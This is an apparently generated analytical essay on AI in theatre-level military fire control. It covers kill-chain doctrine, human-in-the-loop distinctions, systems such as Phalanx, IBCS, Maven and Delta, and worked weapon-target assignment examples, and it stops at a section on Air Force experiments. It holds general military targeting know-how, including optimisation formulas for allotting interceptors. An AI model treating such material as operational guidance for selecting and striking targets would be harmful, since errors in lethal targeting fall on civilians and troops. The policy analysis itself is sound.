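# Should AI run a theatre-level fire control system, and how much autonomy in targeting is acceptable?

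## What fire control is, from one ship to a whole theatre

Fire control is the work of finding, tracking and identifying a target, choosing a weapon for it, and aiming and firing that weapon. A fire control system does some or all of this with radars and other sensors, computers that predict the target's position from the sensor data, and links that carry the aiming point and the firing order to a gun or launcher. Navies and air-defence units have automated parts of the job for decades, mostly within a single ship or missile battery. Armed forces are now connecting sensors and weapons across a theatre, a large region in which one commander directs land, sea and air forces in a war.

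That commander may have hundreds of launchers, on ships, trucks and aircraft, and thousands of possible targets. Someone or something has to decide which weapon fires at which target, in what order, and which targets nobody should fire at. Staff officers do this today, with growing help from software. Whether AI should match weapons to targets is a separate question from whether it should also make the decision to fire, since a commander could delegate the matching and still decide whether to fire.

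### One ship, one gun

The Phalanx gun on US warships performs every step of fire control in one machine. The U.S. Navy's fact sheet *MK 15* (2021) describes it as a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun for stopping missiles and aircraft that have got through the fleet's other defences. It searches for, detects, evaluates, tracks and engages targets by itself, then checks whether it has destroyed them. The Navy first installed one on a ship, the USS Coral Sea, in 1980.

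The automation is needed because time is short. Kunstmann (2025), in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, describes such guns as a last defence when a threat is seconds from impact, with responses faster than a person's reactions. Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that an anti-ship missile flies at 300 metres a second, a little under the speed of sound, and the ship's radar first detects it 24 kilometres away. The crew has 80 seconds before impact. When the missile is 1.5 kilometres away, where a short-range gun might be firing, five seconds remain. A sailor who needs ten seconds to read a screen and press a key is too slow for the gun, but could still approve a longer-range interceptor earlier in the flight. The time available for a human decision therefore depends on which weapon the crew plans to use, even within one engagement.

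Choosing targets is also simple for Phalanx, because it protects one ship, it has one barrel assembly to point, and its targets are things coming fast towards that ship. The crew make their decision earlier, when they switch the gun to automatic.

### The kill chain

The kill chain is the military term for the steps from detecting a target to striking it and assessing the result. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the most recent public edition of US targeting doctrine, lists six: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The Joint Chiefs use them mainly for targets that appear at short notice, such as a mobile missile launcher, but the steps apply just as well to the missile flying at the ship.

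In the find step, the radar picks up a small, fast object low over the water. In doctrine, this is an emerging target, which may or may not turn out to be a real one. To fix it, the crew or the system focuses sensors on it until they have its exact position, its identity and an estimate of the time left. A friendly helicopter or a passing airliner should be ruled out at this step. Tracking means following the object continuously. If the radar loses it among the waves, the crew has to fix it again, and perhaps find it again, while the missile keeps coming.

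In the fourth step, confusingly called "target", the staff decide whether to fire. They confirm that the target fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are a commander's orders on when, where and against whom force may be used. They check for friendly forces in the way, estimate the damage to anything nearby, choose a weapon and approve the engagement. On the ship, this means choosing between an interceptor and the gun, and making sure that no friendly aircraft is in the line of fire. The approval, called weapons release, allows a weapon to be fired at a target.

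The engage step carries out that decision. The order goes to the launcher, the launcher fires, and the crew keeps checking the target's identity in case something changes the decision. In the assess step, they check whether the interceptor hit. If it clearly missed, they may fire again, but they have less time than before.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that finding, fixing, tracking and assessing depend heavily on sensors, while targeting and engaging take more labour, forces and decision-making. AI that is good at reading sensor data therefore helps most with the first four of these steps, but that skill does not establish that it should make the targeting decision. The Joint Chiefs also allow for a platform that carries both the sensor and the weapon to run the early steps almost at once, with a much shorter approval process. Phalanx is the extreme case, since one machine carries out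 all six steps within seconds.

### What changes across a theatre

In networked fire control, the radar that detects a target and the launcher that fires at it can be in different places and belong to different units. The US Army is using the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS) to join its air and missile defences in this way. The Army's *IBCS And The Future Of Offensive And Defensive Integrated Fires* presents IBCS as a move from platform-centred to network-centred fire control, with separate sensors and weapons working as one system.

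If three ships face three incoming missiles and each ship's system works alone, all three may fire at the nearest missile and leave the other two. A shared system can assign each ship a different missile. It can also take account of ammunition, because an interceptor fired at a decoy is not available for the next raid, which may be aimed at someone else. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise commanders to define in advance when, if ever, destroying an urgent threat immediately matters more than avoiding a duplicated shot.

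Land and naval commanders each run their own area, and they must coordinate when one force strikes inside the other's area. Only the commander of the whole joint force may declare a target "time-sensitive", which diverts sensors and weapons from other work. Software that allots weapons across a theatre has to account for these boundaries and permissions as fully as it does for missile ranges.

Other air traffic adds further delay. A rocket flies through airspace also used by helicopters, drones, jets and, in many places, airliners. *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026), an article from the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war institute at the US military academy, explains that artillery staffs cannot clear a shot by themselves. They have to check it against everyone else's use of the airspace, which takes longer when that information is spread across several systems or updated by hand. This coordination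 is dull work and probably one of the easier tasks to give to a machine.

A theatre system also attacks. *Army Theater Fires Command*, from the US research organisation RAND, gives unclassified range estimates for the Army's new ground-launched missiles. The Precision Strike Missile can reach from 60 to more than 499 kilometres, and a hypersonic weapon and a cruise missile can each reach more than 2,000 kilometres. A battery with that reach can hit targets far outside the area of the unit that owns it, so a targeting mistake can do harm much farther away than one made with a ship's gun, which can only hit things close to the ship.

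### Seconds, minutes and days

The case for letting a machine fire without human approval is strongest when there is little time to decide, and the time available varies enormously across a theatre. US doctrine separates deliberate targeting from dynamic targeting. Deliberate targeting covers targets that planners already know about and have checked and scheduled, such as a fuel depot on next week's list. Dynamic targeting covers targets that come up during current operations, usually within the present 24 hours. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general standard of care in both, but accept that planners may know less about a dynamic target before they strike it.

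Whether fire is offensive or defensive does not determine how quickly it must happen. Counterfire, the practice of shooting back at enemy artillery, is an attack on a ground target, yet it must happen within minutes. In the Lieber Institute's example, a friendly rocket takes about a minute to reach an enemy launcher 50 kilometres away. Validating the detection, clearing the airspace, approving the shot and sending the order take another one to two minutes at best, and the enemy crew may have driven off by then. Better software can shorten those steps, but not the rocket's flight time.

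The information available about a target matters as much as the time available. A missile diving at a ship is fairly clearly a threat, and holding fire may mean losing the ship. A radar that traces an enemy rocket back to its launcher shows only where the launcher was at one moment. As the same article points out, it does not show what is around that point or whether the launcher is still there. There could be a school next to it. In a planned strike on a building, there is usually time for a person to check the target, so removing that person saves little time on any single target. The facts that would make the strike wrong are also often ones that no radar collects.

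That argument weakens as the number of targets rises. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* reports a sworn statement by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, that US forces used AI to send more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 separate targets in 96 hours of the 2026 war against Iran. That averages about one target every three minutes. Many teams work in parallel, so the average does not show how long anyone spent on a given target, but at that rate even planned strikes can start to feel urgent.

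US policy already treats fire control on one ship differently from fire control across a theatre. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires a senior review of most autonomous weapons. It exempts those that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attack, provided that a person supervises them and they fire only at objects, not people. The exemption covers networked defence as well as a single ship's gun.

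### In, on and out of the loop

People usually describe the human's role in these systems in relation to a loop, the cycle from detection to firing. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement. For example, an incoming missile appears on a screen, and nothing fires until an officer agrees. With a human on the loop, the system fires by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves or supervises engagements once the system is running. Supervision from on the loop is useful only if the person has time to intervene, and five seconds gives them little chance to do so.

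Decision-support software recommends targets or actions and leaves the decision to a person, whereas an autonomous weapon system, as the directive defines it, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator once someone has activated it. The definition includes systems that an operator supervises. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, described the same distinction to Task & Purpose as one between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it.

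The same network can fall on either side of this line. Suppose an air-defence network has detected twelve missiles and worked out which interceptor should meet each one. If the plan needs an officer's approval, the software is decision support. Changing only one setting, so that the plan goes to the launchers after ten seconds unless the officer cancels it, makes the network an autonomous weapon system under supervision. An order can have nearly the same effect without any change to the software. If a commander under heavy attack tells the officers to approve every plan immediately, a person still presses the key for each shot but doesn't judge any of them.

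Real systems also have this dual role. The Lieber Institute's article describes the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI targeting software, as decision support, but says its designers built it either to send proposed targets to fire control systems or to show them to operators for checking. The Department of Defense partly foresaw this problem. When officials decide whether a weapon system needs senior review, they count it as autonomous if it has both an autonomous mode and a semi-autonomous one, in which it engages only targets an operator has selected. This applies even if the autonomous mode is switched off.

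People may not apply the category of autonomous weapon to software. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from a Washington research institute, argues that officials still picture an autonomous weapon as a drone or a missile, although the directive's test is who selects and engages the target, not what the system is made of. On that reading, orchestration software, which joins many sensors and weapons and assigns them tasks, is an autonomous weapon system if it can choose targets and order strikes without a person. This seems a correct reading of the test, and it matters for a theatre system, where each missile may be simple and the targets are chosen elsewhere. The wider argument over terms is still open. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, treats the lack of any agreed meaning for "autonomous weapons" as a critical gap.

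### Where things stand

Defences on single platforms have been able to fire automatically since 1980, but across a theatre AI makes recommendations. Lyngaas (2026), in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, reports that AI tools, including Anthropic's Claude, flagged potential targets for US commanders in the Iran war, and that Stanley described Maven as in use across the whole department. In March 2026 the Pentagon in effect made Maven the core of its plan to connect all the services' command networks. CSIS cautions that Maven's makers built it for intelligence and targeting, and that it does not yet clear airspace or direct thousands of unmanned craft in real time. Maven is still some way from being a single system that runs all of a theatre's fires.

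The Pentagon says publicly that people make the decisions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate in spring 2026 that "AI is not making lethal decisions". In Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, from June 2026, an official says the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". Taken literally, the official's statement seems to conflict with Phalanx, which does both, unless the official was excluding older automation that is not usually called AI.

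The Army wants AI to do more than make recommendations. In October 2025 Major General Frank Lozano, who ran its missile programmes, told soldiers and suppliers that air defence and long-range strikes would need "AI-enabled fire control" and far smaller crews. Defense One's *The Army wants AI to help man artillery and air defense units* reports that he also conceded that the technology was not ready and that a human could stay in the loop in the near term. Six months later the Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine, which it has not published but Bloomberg News has reviewed. The doctrine says that in current systems a human initiates the action, looks ahead to systems in which AI initiates it while a human monitors, and says that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

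## How software matches weapons to targets across a theatre

A theatre fire control system has to combine sensor reports, classify what they show, rank the targets, assign weapons to them, clear the airspace, issue the firing order and assess the damage. Software already helps with all of these jobs, but different jobs need different kinds of software. Some programs apply fixed rules and some solve optimisation problems. Others are machine-learning models, which are trained on examples and now include the large language models behind chatbots. Each kind tends to make different mistakes, and a mistake in an early job leads to mistakes in the later ones.

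### From sensor reports to a ranked list

Sensor fusion combines the reports of several sensors into one track for each object. Suppose two radars each report an aircraft, the reported positions are 400 metres apart, and each radar can be wrong by 300 metres. There may be one aircraft or two. Fusion software predicts where each known object should be by now, compares the new reports with those predictions and estimates which reports belong together. Most of the mathematics is statistics that predates modern machine learning. The software's typical errors are splitting one object into two tracks, which can waste an interceptor on something that isn't there, and merging two objects into one track, which can let a missile through.

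Classification puts a label on each track. In air defence, simple rules can classify many aircraft: one that answers the right identification signal is friendly, and one that keeps to a published airway at a steady height is probably an airliner. Classifying objects in pictures requires machine learning. Engineers train a computer-vision model on many labelled images of, say, missile launchers until it can mark launchers in new images. The model is weakest on things its training images did not cover, such as a launcher under netting or a lorry of similar shape.

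Jesse Crifasi, a retired US Army targeting officer, draws on a naval engineering study in an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy. The study examined eight AI methods and found several unsuitable for targeting. Random forests, which pool the answers of many decision trees, produce results without an explanation, and a commander has to be able to justify a strike. Advanced neural networks need large sets of labelled examples, which units in the field often lack. Naive Bayes methods treat speed, altitude and heading as unrelated clues. An aircraft coming in to land is slow, low and pointed at the runway, so such a method counts one clue three times and gives its answer too high a probability.

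Crifasi still recommends deep learning, which uses large neural networks, for recognising targets. That is reasonable if a person checks each label before anyone acts on it. Without that check, the lack of an explanation for the label becomes a much more serious objection.

Ranking orders the targets by importance and urgency. For incoming missiles, this is mostly a calculation based on the time to impact and the value of whatever each missile is heading for. For ground targets, it is largely office work. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes how US staffs prepare the prioritised target list for each day's air operations. The work takes about 24 hours of a 72-hour planning cycle, and in recent operations staffs have done most of it in Excel and PowerPoint. Different headquarters end up with different versions of the list, which risks harm to civilians or friendly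 troops.

Even a correct ranking is not enough to assign weapons. It shows that missile A matters more than missile B, but the best allocation also depends on how much more it matters.

### The weapon-target assignment problem

Weapon-target assignment is the problem of allotting a limited stock of weapons to many targets so as to get the best expected result. Researchers have worked on it since the 1950s. In the static version, the planner knows all the targets and weapons in advance and fires everything in one round. Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues (2003), in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem*, write it like this:

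$$\text{minimise} \quad \sum_{j=1}^{n} V_j \prod_{i=1}^{m} (1-p_{ij})^{x_{ij}} \qquad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{j=1}^{n} x_{ij} \le W_i \ \text{ for every } i$$

- $j$ numbers the targets, from 1 to $n$, and $i$ numbers the types of weapon, from 1 to $m$.
- $V_j$ is the value of target $j$. In defence, it is the value of what an incoming missile threatens.
- $p_{ij}$ is the probability that one weapon of type $i$ destroys target $j$, so $1-p_{ij}$ is the probability that the target survives that weapon.
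- $x_{ij}$ is the number of weapons of type $i$ to fire at target $j$. The software has to choose these numbers, and they must be whole.
- $W_i$ is the number of weapons of type $i$ in stock.

The product is the chance that a target survives everything fired at it. Multiplying that chance by the target's value and adding this up across all targets gives the total target value expected to survive. In defence, this total is the expected loss from missiles that get through.

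Suppose a battery has three identical interceptors, each with a 0.7 chance of a hit, and faces two incoming missiles. Missile A is heading for an air base that the staff value at 10, and missile B for a power station that they value at 4. Firing two interceptors at A leaves it a 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 chance of getting through, for an expected loss of 0.9. Firing one at B leaves it a 0.3 chance, for an expected loss of 1.2. The total expected loss is 2.1, the lowest of any split. If the staff then learn that the power station supplies a hospital, they might raise its value to 20.

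| Interceptors on A and B | Expected loss if B's target is worth 4 | Expected loss if B's target is worth 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0 | 4.27 | 20.27 |
| 2 and 1 | 2.10 | 6.90 |
| 1 and 2 | 3.36 | 4.80 |
| 0 and 3 | 10.11 | 10.54 |

The best split reverses, although the missiles and interceptors are the same. If the staff had valued the power station at less than 0.9, the best plan would have sent all three interceptors at A and left the power station undefended. Whoever sets the values decides what to protect, perhaps months before the attack, and the optimiser only carries out that decision. An officer who approves each launch without seeing the values has no say in that decision.

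How much an unfired interceptor is worth is another judgement of this kind. If the staff value it at 3, the best plan in the original example fires one interceptor at A and none at B, because the next most useful shot would save only 2.8. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) treats weapon cost as a second goal beside the damage to targets. This produces a range of plans that trade cost against damage, and someone has to pick one.

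The formula also leaves out anything that nobody has put a number on. In an attack, $V_j$ measures what a target's destruction is worth to the attacker, and no term covers harm to people nearby. Planners can add that harm as a cost, or forbid a target by setting the number of weapons allowed on it to zero, but they have to do so deliberately. *Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) states that advanced assignment algorithms minimise collateral damage, but its own objective counts only the surviving value of the targets and the cost of the weapons.

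### Why large cases are hard

Three identical interceptors can be divided between two missiles in four ways, if all are used. Twenty different weapons can be assigned to 20 targets in 20²⁰ ways, or about 10²⁶. A computer that checked a billion plans a second would need more than three billion years to check them all. The planner also can't choose weapons for each target separately, because a weapon used on one target is not available for another, and the benefit of a second shot at a target depends on the first.

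Ahuja and colleagues cite a 1986 proof that matching weapons to targets is an NP-complete problem. No known method solves every case without the computing time growing explosively as the numbers of weapons and targets increase, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Some special cases are easy, such as when all the weapons are identical or when each target can receive only one.

A common shortcut, maximum marginal return, picks the single shot that most reduces the expected loss, assigns it, and repeats until the weapons run out. It gives the best answer in the original example, where the first interceptor goes to A and saves 7, the next goes to B and saves 2.8, and the last goes to A and saves 2.1.

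The shortcut can fail badly when the weapons differ. Suppose two threats, A and B, each endanger something worth 10. The defenders have a modern interceptor with a 0.9 chance of stopping A and a 0.8 chance of stopping B, and an old one with a 0.85 chance against A but only 0.1 against B. The shortcut assigns the modern interceptor to A because that is the biggest single gain, leaving the old one for B, and the expected loss is 10. Swapping the two interceptors cuts it to 3.5.

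Exact methods have improved greatly. In 2003, Ahuja and colleagues could solve cases with up to 80 weapons and 80 targets exactly, and get very close to the best answer for 200 of each within seconds. Bertsimas and Paskov (2025), in *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut*, handle 10,000 weapons and targets on a laptop. Mammadov and colleagues still describe exact methods as impractical at realistic scale, but that seems out of date for the static problem. The 1986 proof is about the worst cases, and those that come up in practice may be much easier.

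In a real battle, however, new missiles appear, launchers run out, and the defenders can sometimes see the result of one shot before they take the next. In the original example, the battery could fire one interceptor at each missile, wait, and use the third on A if A survives, or on B if only B does. That lowers the expected loss from 2.1 to about 1.5, and nearly half the time the battery keeps its third interceptor. Defenders call this shoot-look-shoot. It works only if there is time for a second shot, and software that plans for it has to weigh every possible result of the first.

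The input numbers are probably a bigger weakness than the computing. Multiplying the survival chances assumes that shots succeed or fail independently. If a decoy that fools one interceptor fools every interceptor of that type, a second shot adds nothing, and the plan with an expected loss of 2.1 really has one of 4.2. The stock figures may also be wrong. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that Army units' reports of their remaining ammunition have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. An optimiser's output will look just as precise when the independence assumption or the stock figures are wrong.

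### Airspace, orders and damage

After the software pairs a weapon with a target, staff have to clear the weapon's path through shared airspace. Fixed rules work well for this if the data is complete. Usually, when the process fails, an entry is missing or out of date, for example because a small unit launched a drone without telling anyone, and the program wrongly shows the path as clear.

Aircraft make the planning harder because planners have to match each weapon to an aircraft that can deliver it, then find a crew, escorts and refuelling tankers. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco compare the scheduling to routing parcel deliveries and consider it well suited to software, but they do not think software can replace the crews' judgement in planning a mission. Even the choice of bomb depends on whether the commander wants a building out of use for a week, out of use permanently, or left standing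 with its contents destroyed.

To issue the order, software fills in a fixed-format message and sends it to the launcher's own system. This prevents the errors people make when retyping coordinates, but it also removes a point at which someone might have noticed that the coordinates were wrong.

Language models can help draft the longer written instructions that go with an air plan. Crifasi warns that an off-the-shelf model may misread military terms. In US doctrine, for example, to "destroy" a target means to leave it unable to perform its main function for the rest of the mission, not just to damage it. A model given the manual would probably get this right. Planning in space and time is harder. In October 2025, Defense One reported that language models could not yet do the spatial reasoning that Army fire control needs. Models have improved quickly since then, so that finding is weak evidence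 about current models unless a new test confirms it.

To assess damage, image models compare pictures from before and after a strike, and language models can sort through pilots' reports. A hole in a roof is easy to see, but it may be hard to tell whether the radar inside still works. The threat remains if the assessment wrongly counts a target as destroyed, and the system fires another weapon at it if the assessment wrongly counts it as intact. In shoot-look-shoot, either error directly affects the next assignment.

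### Maven Smart System

Maven Smart System is a map-based program that the software company Palantir develops for the Pentagon. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how people use it. In 2024, the program drew on 179 data sources at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East. Computer-vision models search drone and satellite pictures and put a yellow box around each possible target. Analysts review the labels. A user then picks a target, and an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or launchers that could strike it, using factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result through the same program.

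After a person approves, Maven can send the target data and the fire order directly to the system that controls Army and Marine artillery, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco explain. The software does much of the work of finding targets, comparing options and completing paperwork, while people confirm the labels, choose the target and order the strike. Maven's language models, which Anthropic has supplied, answer questions in ordinary English and look for patterns across thousands of detections, and can also suggest courses of action.

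In the public demonstrations that CSIS describes, the software ranks weapons for one target at a time. This is easier than weapon-target assignment, but it has the same weakness as the greedy shortcut, because the best launcher for one target may be the only one that can reach the next. Users can correct for this if they know what other targets are coming, but they may lack that knowledge when many users work in parallel on different targets.

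On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, a formal programme with its own line in the defence budget, by the end of September. Every regional US command was already using it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), a former senior defence official distinguishes a platform for sharing information from one for command and control. The official worries that the Pentagon could start to run targeting from Maven, which until now has produced targets for people to review. The budget change does not settle whether this will happen. Maven is already linked to the guns, so that depends on who has to approve an order before it goes out.

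### IBCS

The Army's air defence network, IBCS, automates more of the early work than Maven does, and its picture is easier to interpret because most of what it tracks is flying. DOT&E's *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)*, an assessment by the Pentagon's test office, lists the network's main parts: Sentinel and Patriot radars, Patriot launchers, the relays that connect them, and the operations centres where soldiers work. The software merges the radar data into a single air picture. A battery can also defend a larger area by firing on another battery's radar data, according to CSIS's *Integrated Air and Missile Defense Battle Command System (IBCS)*.

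IBCS also helps choose the weapon. The U.S. Army calls the principle "any sensor, best weapon" and wants to save its most advanced interceptors for the most dangerous threats, which amounts to assigning a value to each type of interceptor. Shephard's *Northrop Grumman pushing ahead with smaller Integrated Battle Command System* describes this function as support for human decisions and says the manufacturer wants to improve the system's AI. Soldiers in the operations centres monitor and direct the engagements.

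The Army has also built a prototype that links this defence to attack. When a radar detects a missile launch, IBCS works out the launch point and passes it to friendly long-range weapons. The Army says the data goes forward for "automated engagement or rapid-human decision", which covers both an autonomous weapon system and decision support. The difference matters here because the radar data does not show who else is at the launch point.

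There is little public evidence of how well IBCS works. *IBCS coordinates cruise missile intercepts in key follow-on operational test* (Sherman, 2025) reports that soldiers used it to shoot down two manoeuvring cruise missiles in October 2025. That was a success, but it doesn't show that IBCS could handle a raid of fifty. The Army can't stage such a raid with live missiles very often, so it depends on simulation. DOT&E judged a November 2023 test inadequate for assessing how effective a new radar for the network would be, because the radar's simulation tools were immature and not yet accredited. In its report for 2024, DOT&E was still asking the Army to show that it had fixed faults from earlier testing, the details of which are secret.

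### Delta

Ukraine's Delta started in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers made for soldiers in the Donbas. According to CSIS, it grew one application at a time, at the request of front-line units. It now takes in data from drones, commercial satellites, microphones that listen for aircraft, electronic-warfare sensors and allied intelligence. Civilians add sightings through a chatbot. Delta keeps friendly drones out of each other's way, helps users tell friend from foe, and streams live video with AI analysis.

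Dan Driscoll, the US Army secretary, told senators that Delta joins every drone, sensor and weapon in one network. Delta is not an automatic fire control system, however. None of the functions that CSIS lists allots weapons to targets, and a commander still decides whether to strike. A typical attack with one small piloted drone takes three to six people, including the pilot, someone to watch the sensor feeds, an engineer and the commander. Delta gives them all the same picture, which is a large part of what a theatre system needs, but they match weapons to targets themselves.

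### Many systems in one theatre

Separate systems risk duplicating shots. In the original example, if three ships have one interceptor each and cannot share a plan, all three fire at missile A, where a single interceptor does the most good. The expected loss is 4.27, about double that of the shared plan, although each ship made the best choice it could by itself.

US forces have many such splits between systems. Maven is supposed to be the backbone, but CSIS points out that the Navy has Project Overmatch, the Air Force has its Advanced Battle Management System, and the Army is building Next Generation Command and Control, and their aims overlap. Drone manufacturers add software that controls only their own drones. The Army's new system is meant to replace separate programs for fires, logistics and airspace. The general whose division tested it called it "functional but not optimized" in DVIDS's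 *Army leaders*, from July 2026.

The Pentagon's AI chief says that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems (Croxton, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, 2026), and in October 2026 the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026). Wider access does not by itself create a shared plan. In August, people who spoke to DefenseScoop for *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) said that the Pentagon had shown little evidence of Maven moving beyond fragmented deployments as a command system. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco conclude that, for air planning and ammunition supply, writing the software is easier than getting the data, much of which sits in individual units' spreadsheets and slides.

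Mammadov and colleagues warn that connecting everything to one central computer creates a bottleneck and a single point of failure, which an enemy would have every reason to attack. In their alternative, each unit calculates how much its own weapon would reduce the expected loss, given the plan so far, and sends that figure to its neighbours as a bid. The units keep the best bids, accept any that do not conflict, and repeat the process. They exchange few messages, which helps them hide because radio signals give away their positions. In simulations, the method outperformed two earlier distributed methods.

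Each unit in this scheme can bid without knowing what weapons the others have or how many other units there are. But all units need the same list of targets with the same values, so someone still has to set those values for the whole theatre. If an officer wanted to approve the plan as a whole, the units would also have to hold fire until the bidding had finished and the result was on screen.

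## The argument for letting AI run the whole chain

US commanders say that AI will speed up targeting while people keep the decision to fire. Some officers and analysts doubt that this division of labour can last. Few of them make the whole case for handing the decision to software, but between them they have argued for most parts of it. Put together, the case has five premises:

1. Attacks and targets now come faster and in greater numbers than people can handle. Matthew Isler, a retired US Air Force brigadier general, argues that air and missile defence has reached a structural limit, according to Laird (2026), in *From Kill Chain to Kill Web*.
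2. Automating single steps leaves the person as the bottleneck, so the big gain comes from automating the whole chain. CSIS holds that human operators cannot keep pace with the data and decisions of future uncrewed forces. It expects orchestration software eventually to make decisions all the way from detection to strike.
3. One system that sees all the sensors and stocks allots weapons better than separate units do. CSIS wants software that lets an Army drone direct a Navy munition that happens to be closer to the target.
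4. Rivals will do it, and the slower side will lose. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, an article from the US Army War College, warns that if adversaries field autonomous systems faster, American superiority will last for shorter and shorter periods.
5. Machines can be more accurate and more restrained than tired, frightened people. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has made this case since the 2000s.

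The conclusion follows only if the premises justify letting software make the decision to fire, not just do the work that leads up to it.

### Twenty missiles and one operator

A sea-skimming missile flies a few metres above the water, so the curve of the Earth hides it for most of its flight. A radar 25 metres up a ship's mast can first detect a missile flying at 5 metres when it is about 30 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, the missile arrives 100 seconds later. If twenty arrive together and one operator has to approve every shot in turn, the operator has less than five seconds for each, because the last interceptor must launch some time before the last missile reaches the ship.

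The five-second figure depends on how many people are watching and from where. An aircraft flying high above the fleet might detect the same missiles at 150 kilometres, 500 seconds before they arrive.

| Time per missile in a raid of twenty | One operator | Four operators |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's radar, 30 km | 5 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Aircraft's radar, 150 km | 25 seconds | 100 seconds |

Networked fire control is meant to pass the aircraft's picture to the ship. The same network that would let AI run the chain can therefore give people more time, at least until the enemy shoots down the aircraft or fires a hundred missiles instead of twenty.

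The operator can also decide once for the whole raid. If twenty objects are skimming the sea at 300 metres a second from a hostile coast, the operator can judge them more or less together and has most of the 100 seconds to do so. The software can then assign and fire the interceptors by itself. One of the twenty might be something else, and nobody would look at it separately. But this arrangement keeps a person's judgement in the engagement, and a raid like this leaves no time for much more. Even Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants Congress to guarantee people a minimum time to decide before an autonomous system kills, would exempt time-critical defences.

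A large attack can still leave defenders time to react. According to CSIS, Russia attacked Ukrainian cities with about 5,300 Shahed-type drones and 222 missiles in October 2025, or roughly 170 drones a day. A propeller-driven Shahed flies at around 50 metres a second, so it needs ten minutes to cover the 30 kilometres that a missile flying at 300 metres a second covers in 100 seconds. These drones exhaust the defenders' ammunition and operators long before they leave people too little time to react. Software that helps share out the work would relieve most of that strain, even if it never fired a weapon by itself.

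### Targets that stay where they are

The deadline for a planned strike on a bridge or a fuel depot comes from the attacker's own plan. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that AI could let US air planners shorten their 72-hour cycle. This may be useful, but the planners do not face the time limit that an incoming missile imposes on defenders.

Commanders face time pressure when they want to hit many targets at once. US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase on what was possible before. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that Army leaders hope to make 1,000 good decisions an hour on whether to strike or dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 people shared those decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per target. If only four of them had the authority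 to decide, each would have about 14 seconds. That is less time than four operators get in the missile raid with only a ship's radar, and here the commanders set the pace themselves.

They may have good reasons. A missile launcher that survives today may fire tonight, and an attack on an air-defence network works better if it hits everything before the defenders can react. Some targets also move. The Lieber Institute notes that the Army has turned back to counterfire after two decades of wars in which the United States controlled the air, and in counterfire a few minutes' delay can mean hitting an empty field. So the first premise extends to some offensive fire, against launchers that are about to shoot or drive away. For a fixed target, it mostly supports starting the checks earlier or assigning more people to them.

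### How much of the delay is human

The idea that people become the bottleneck has sound arithmetic behind it. Computer engineers know it as Amdahl's law. If people keep a share $h$ of the original working time, and software reduces everything else to nothing, the job can become at most

$$\frac{1}{h}$$

times faster. When a person's approval takes six minutes of an hour-long process, the limit is tenfold, however good the software. Anyone who wants a hundredfold gain has to cut the approval itself.

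The size of $h$ is therefore what matters. In an interview quoted by CSIS, Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. If those figures are roughly right, automating the data gathering alone could make the work up to 33 times faster while people still did all the analysis. Most of the available gain would therefore come without removing anyone from the decision.

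The bottleneck argument is much stronger for short-range fire than for a strike across the theatre, because short-range weapons take less time to arrive. Suppose the software plans a strike in one minute, an officer takes five to approve it, and the aircraft needs 40 to arrive. Dropping the approval cuts the total from 46 minutes to 41. If the target were only a few minutes' flight from the launcher, the same five minutes would be most of the delay.

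Senior commanders agree that AI can speed up targeting but reject letting it decide what to shoot. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the Iran war, wrote in March 2026 that AI could do in seconds what used to take hours or days, and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. CSET quotes him with approval and recommends software for much more than targeting, including ammunition supply.

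### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has run the most detailed public tests of how much AI speeds up this work. In its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, companies and military programmers spend about two weeks building software. Battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation, then use it in simulated combat. The Air Force divides command into 52 kinds of decision, and each 2025 experiment covered one of them.

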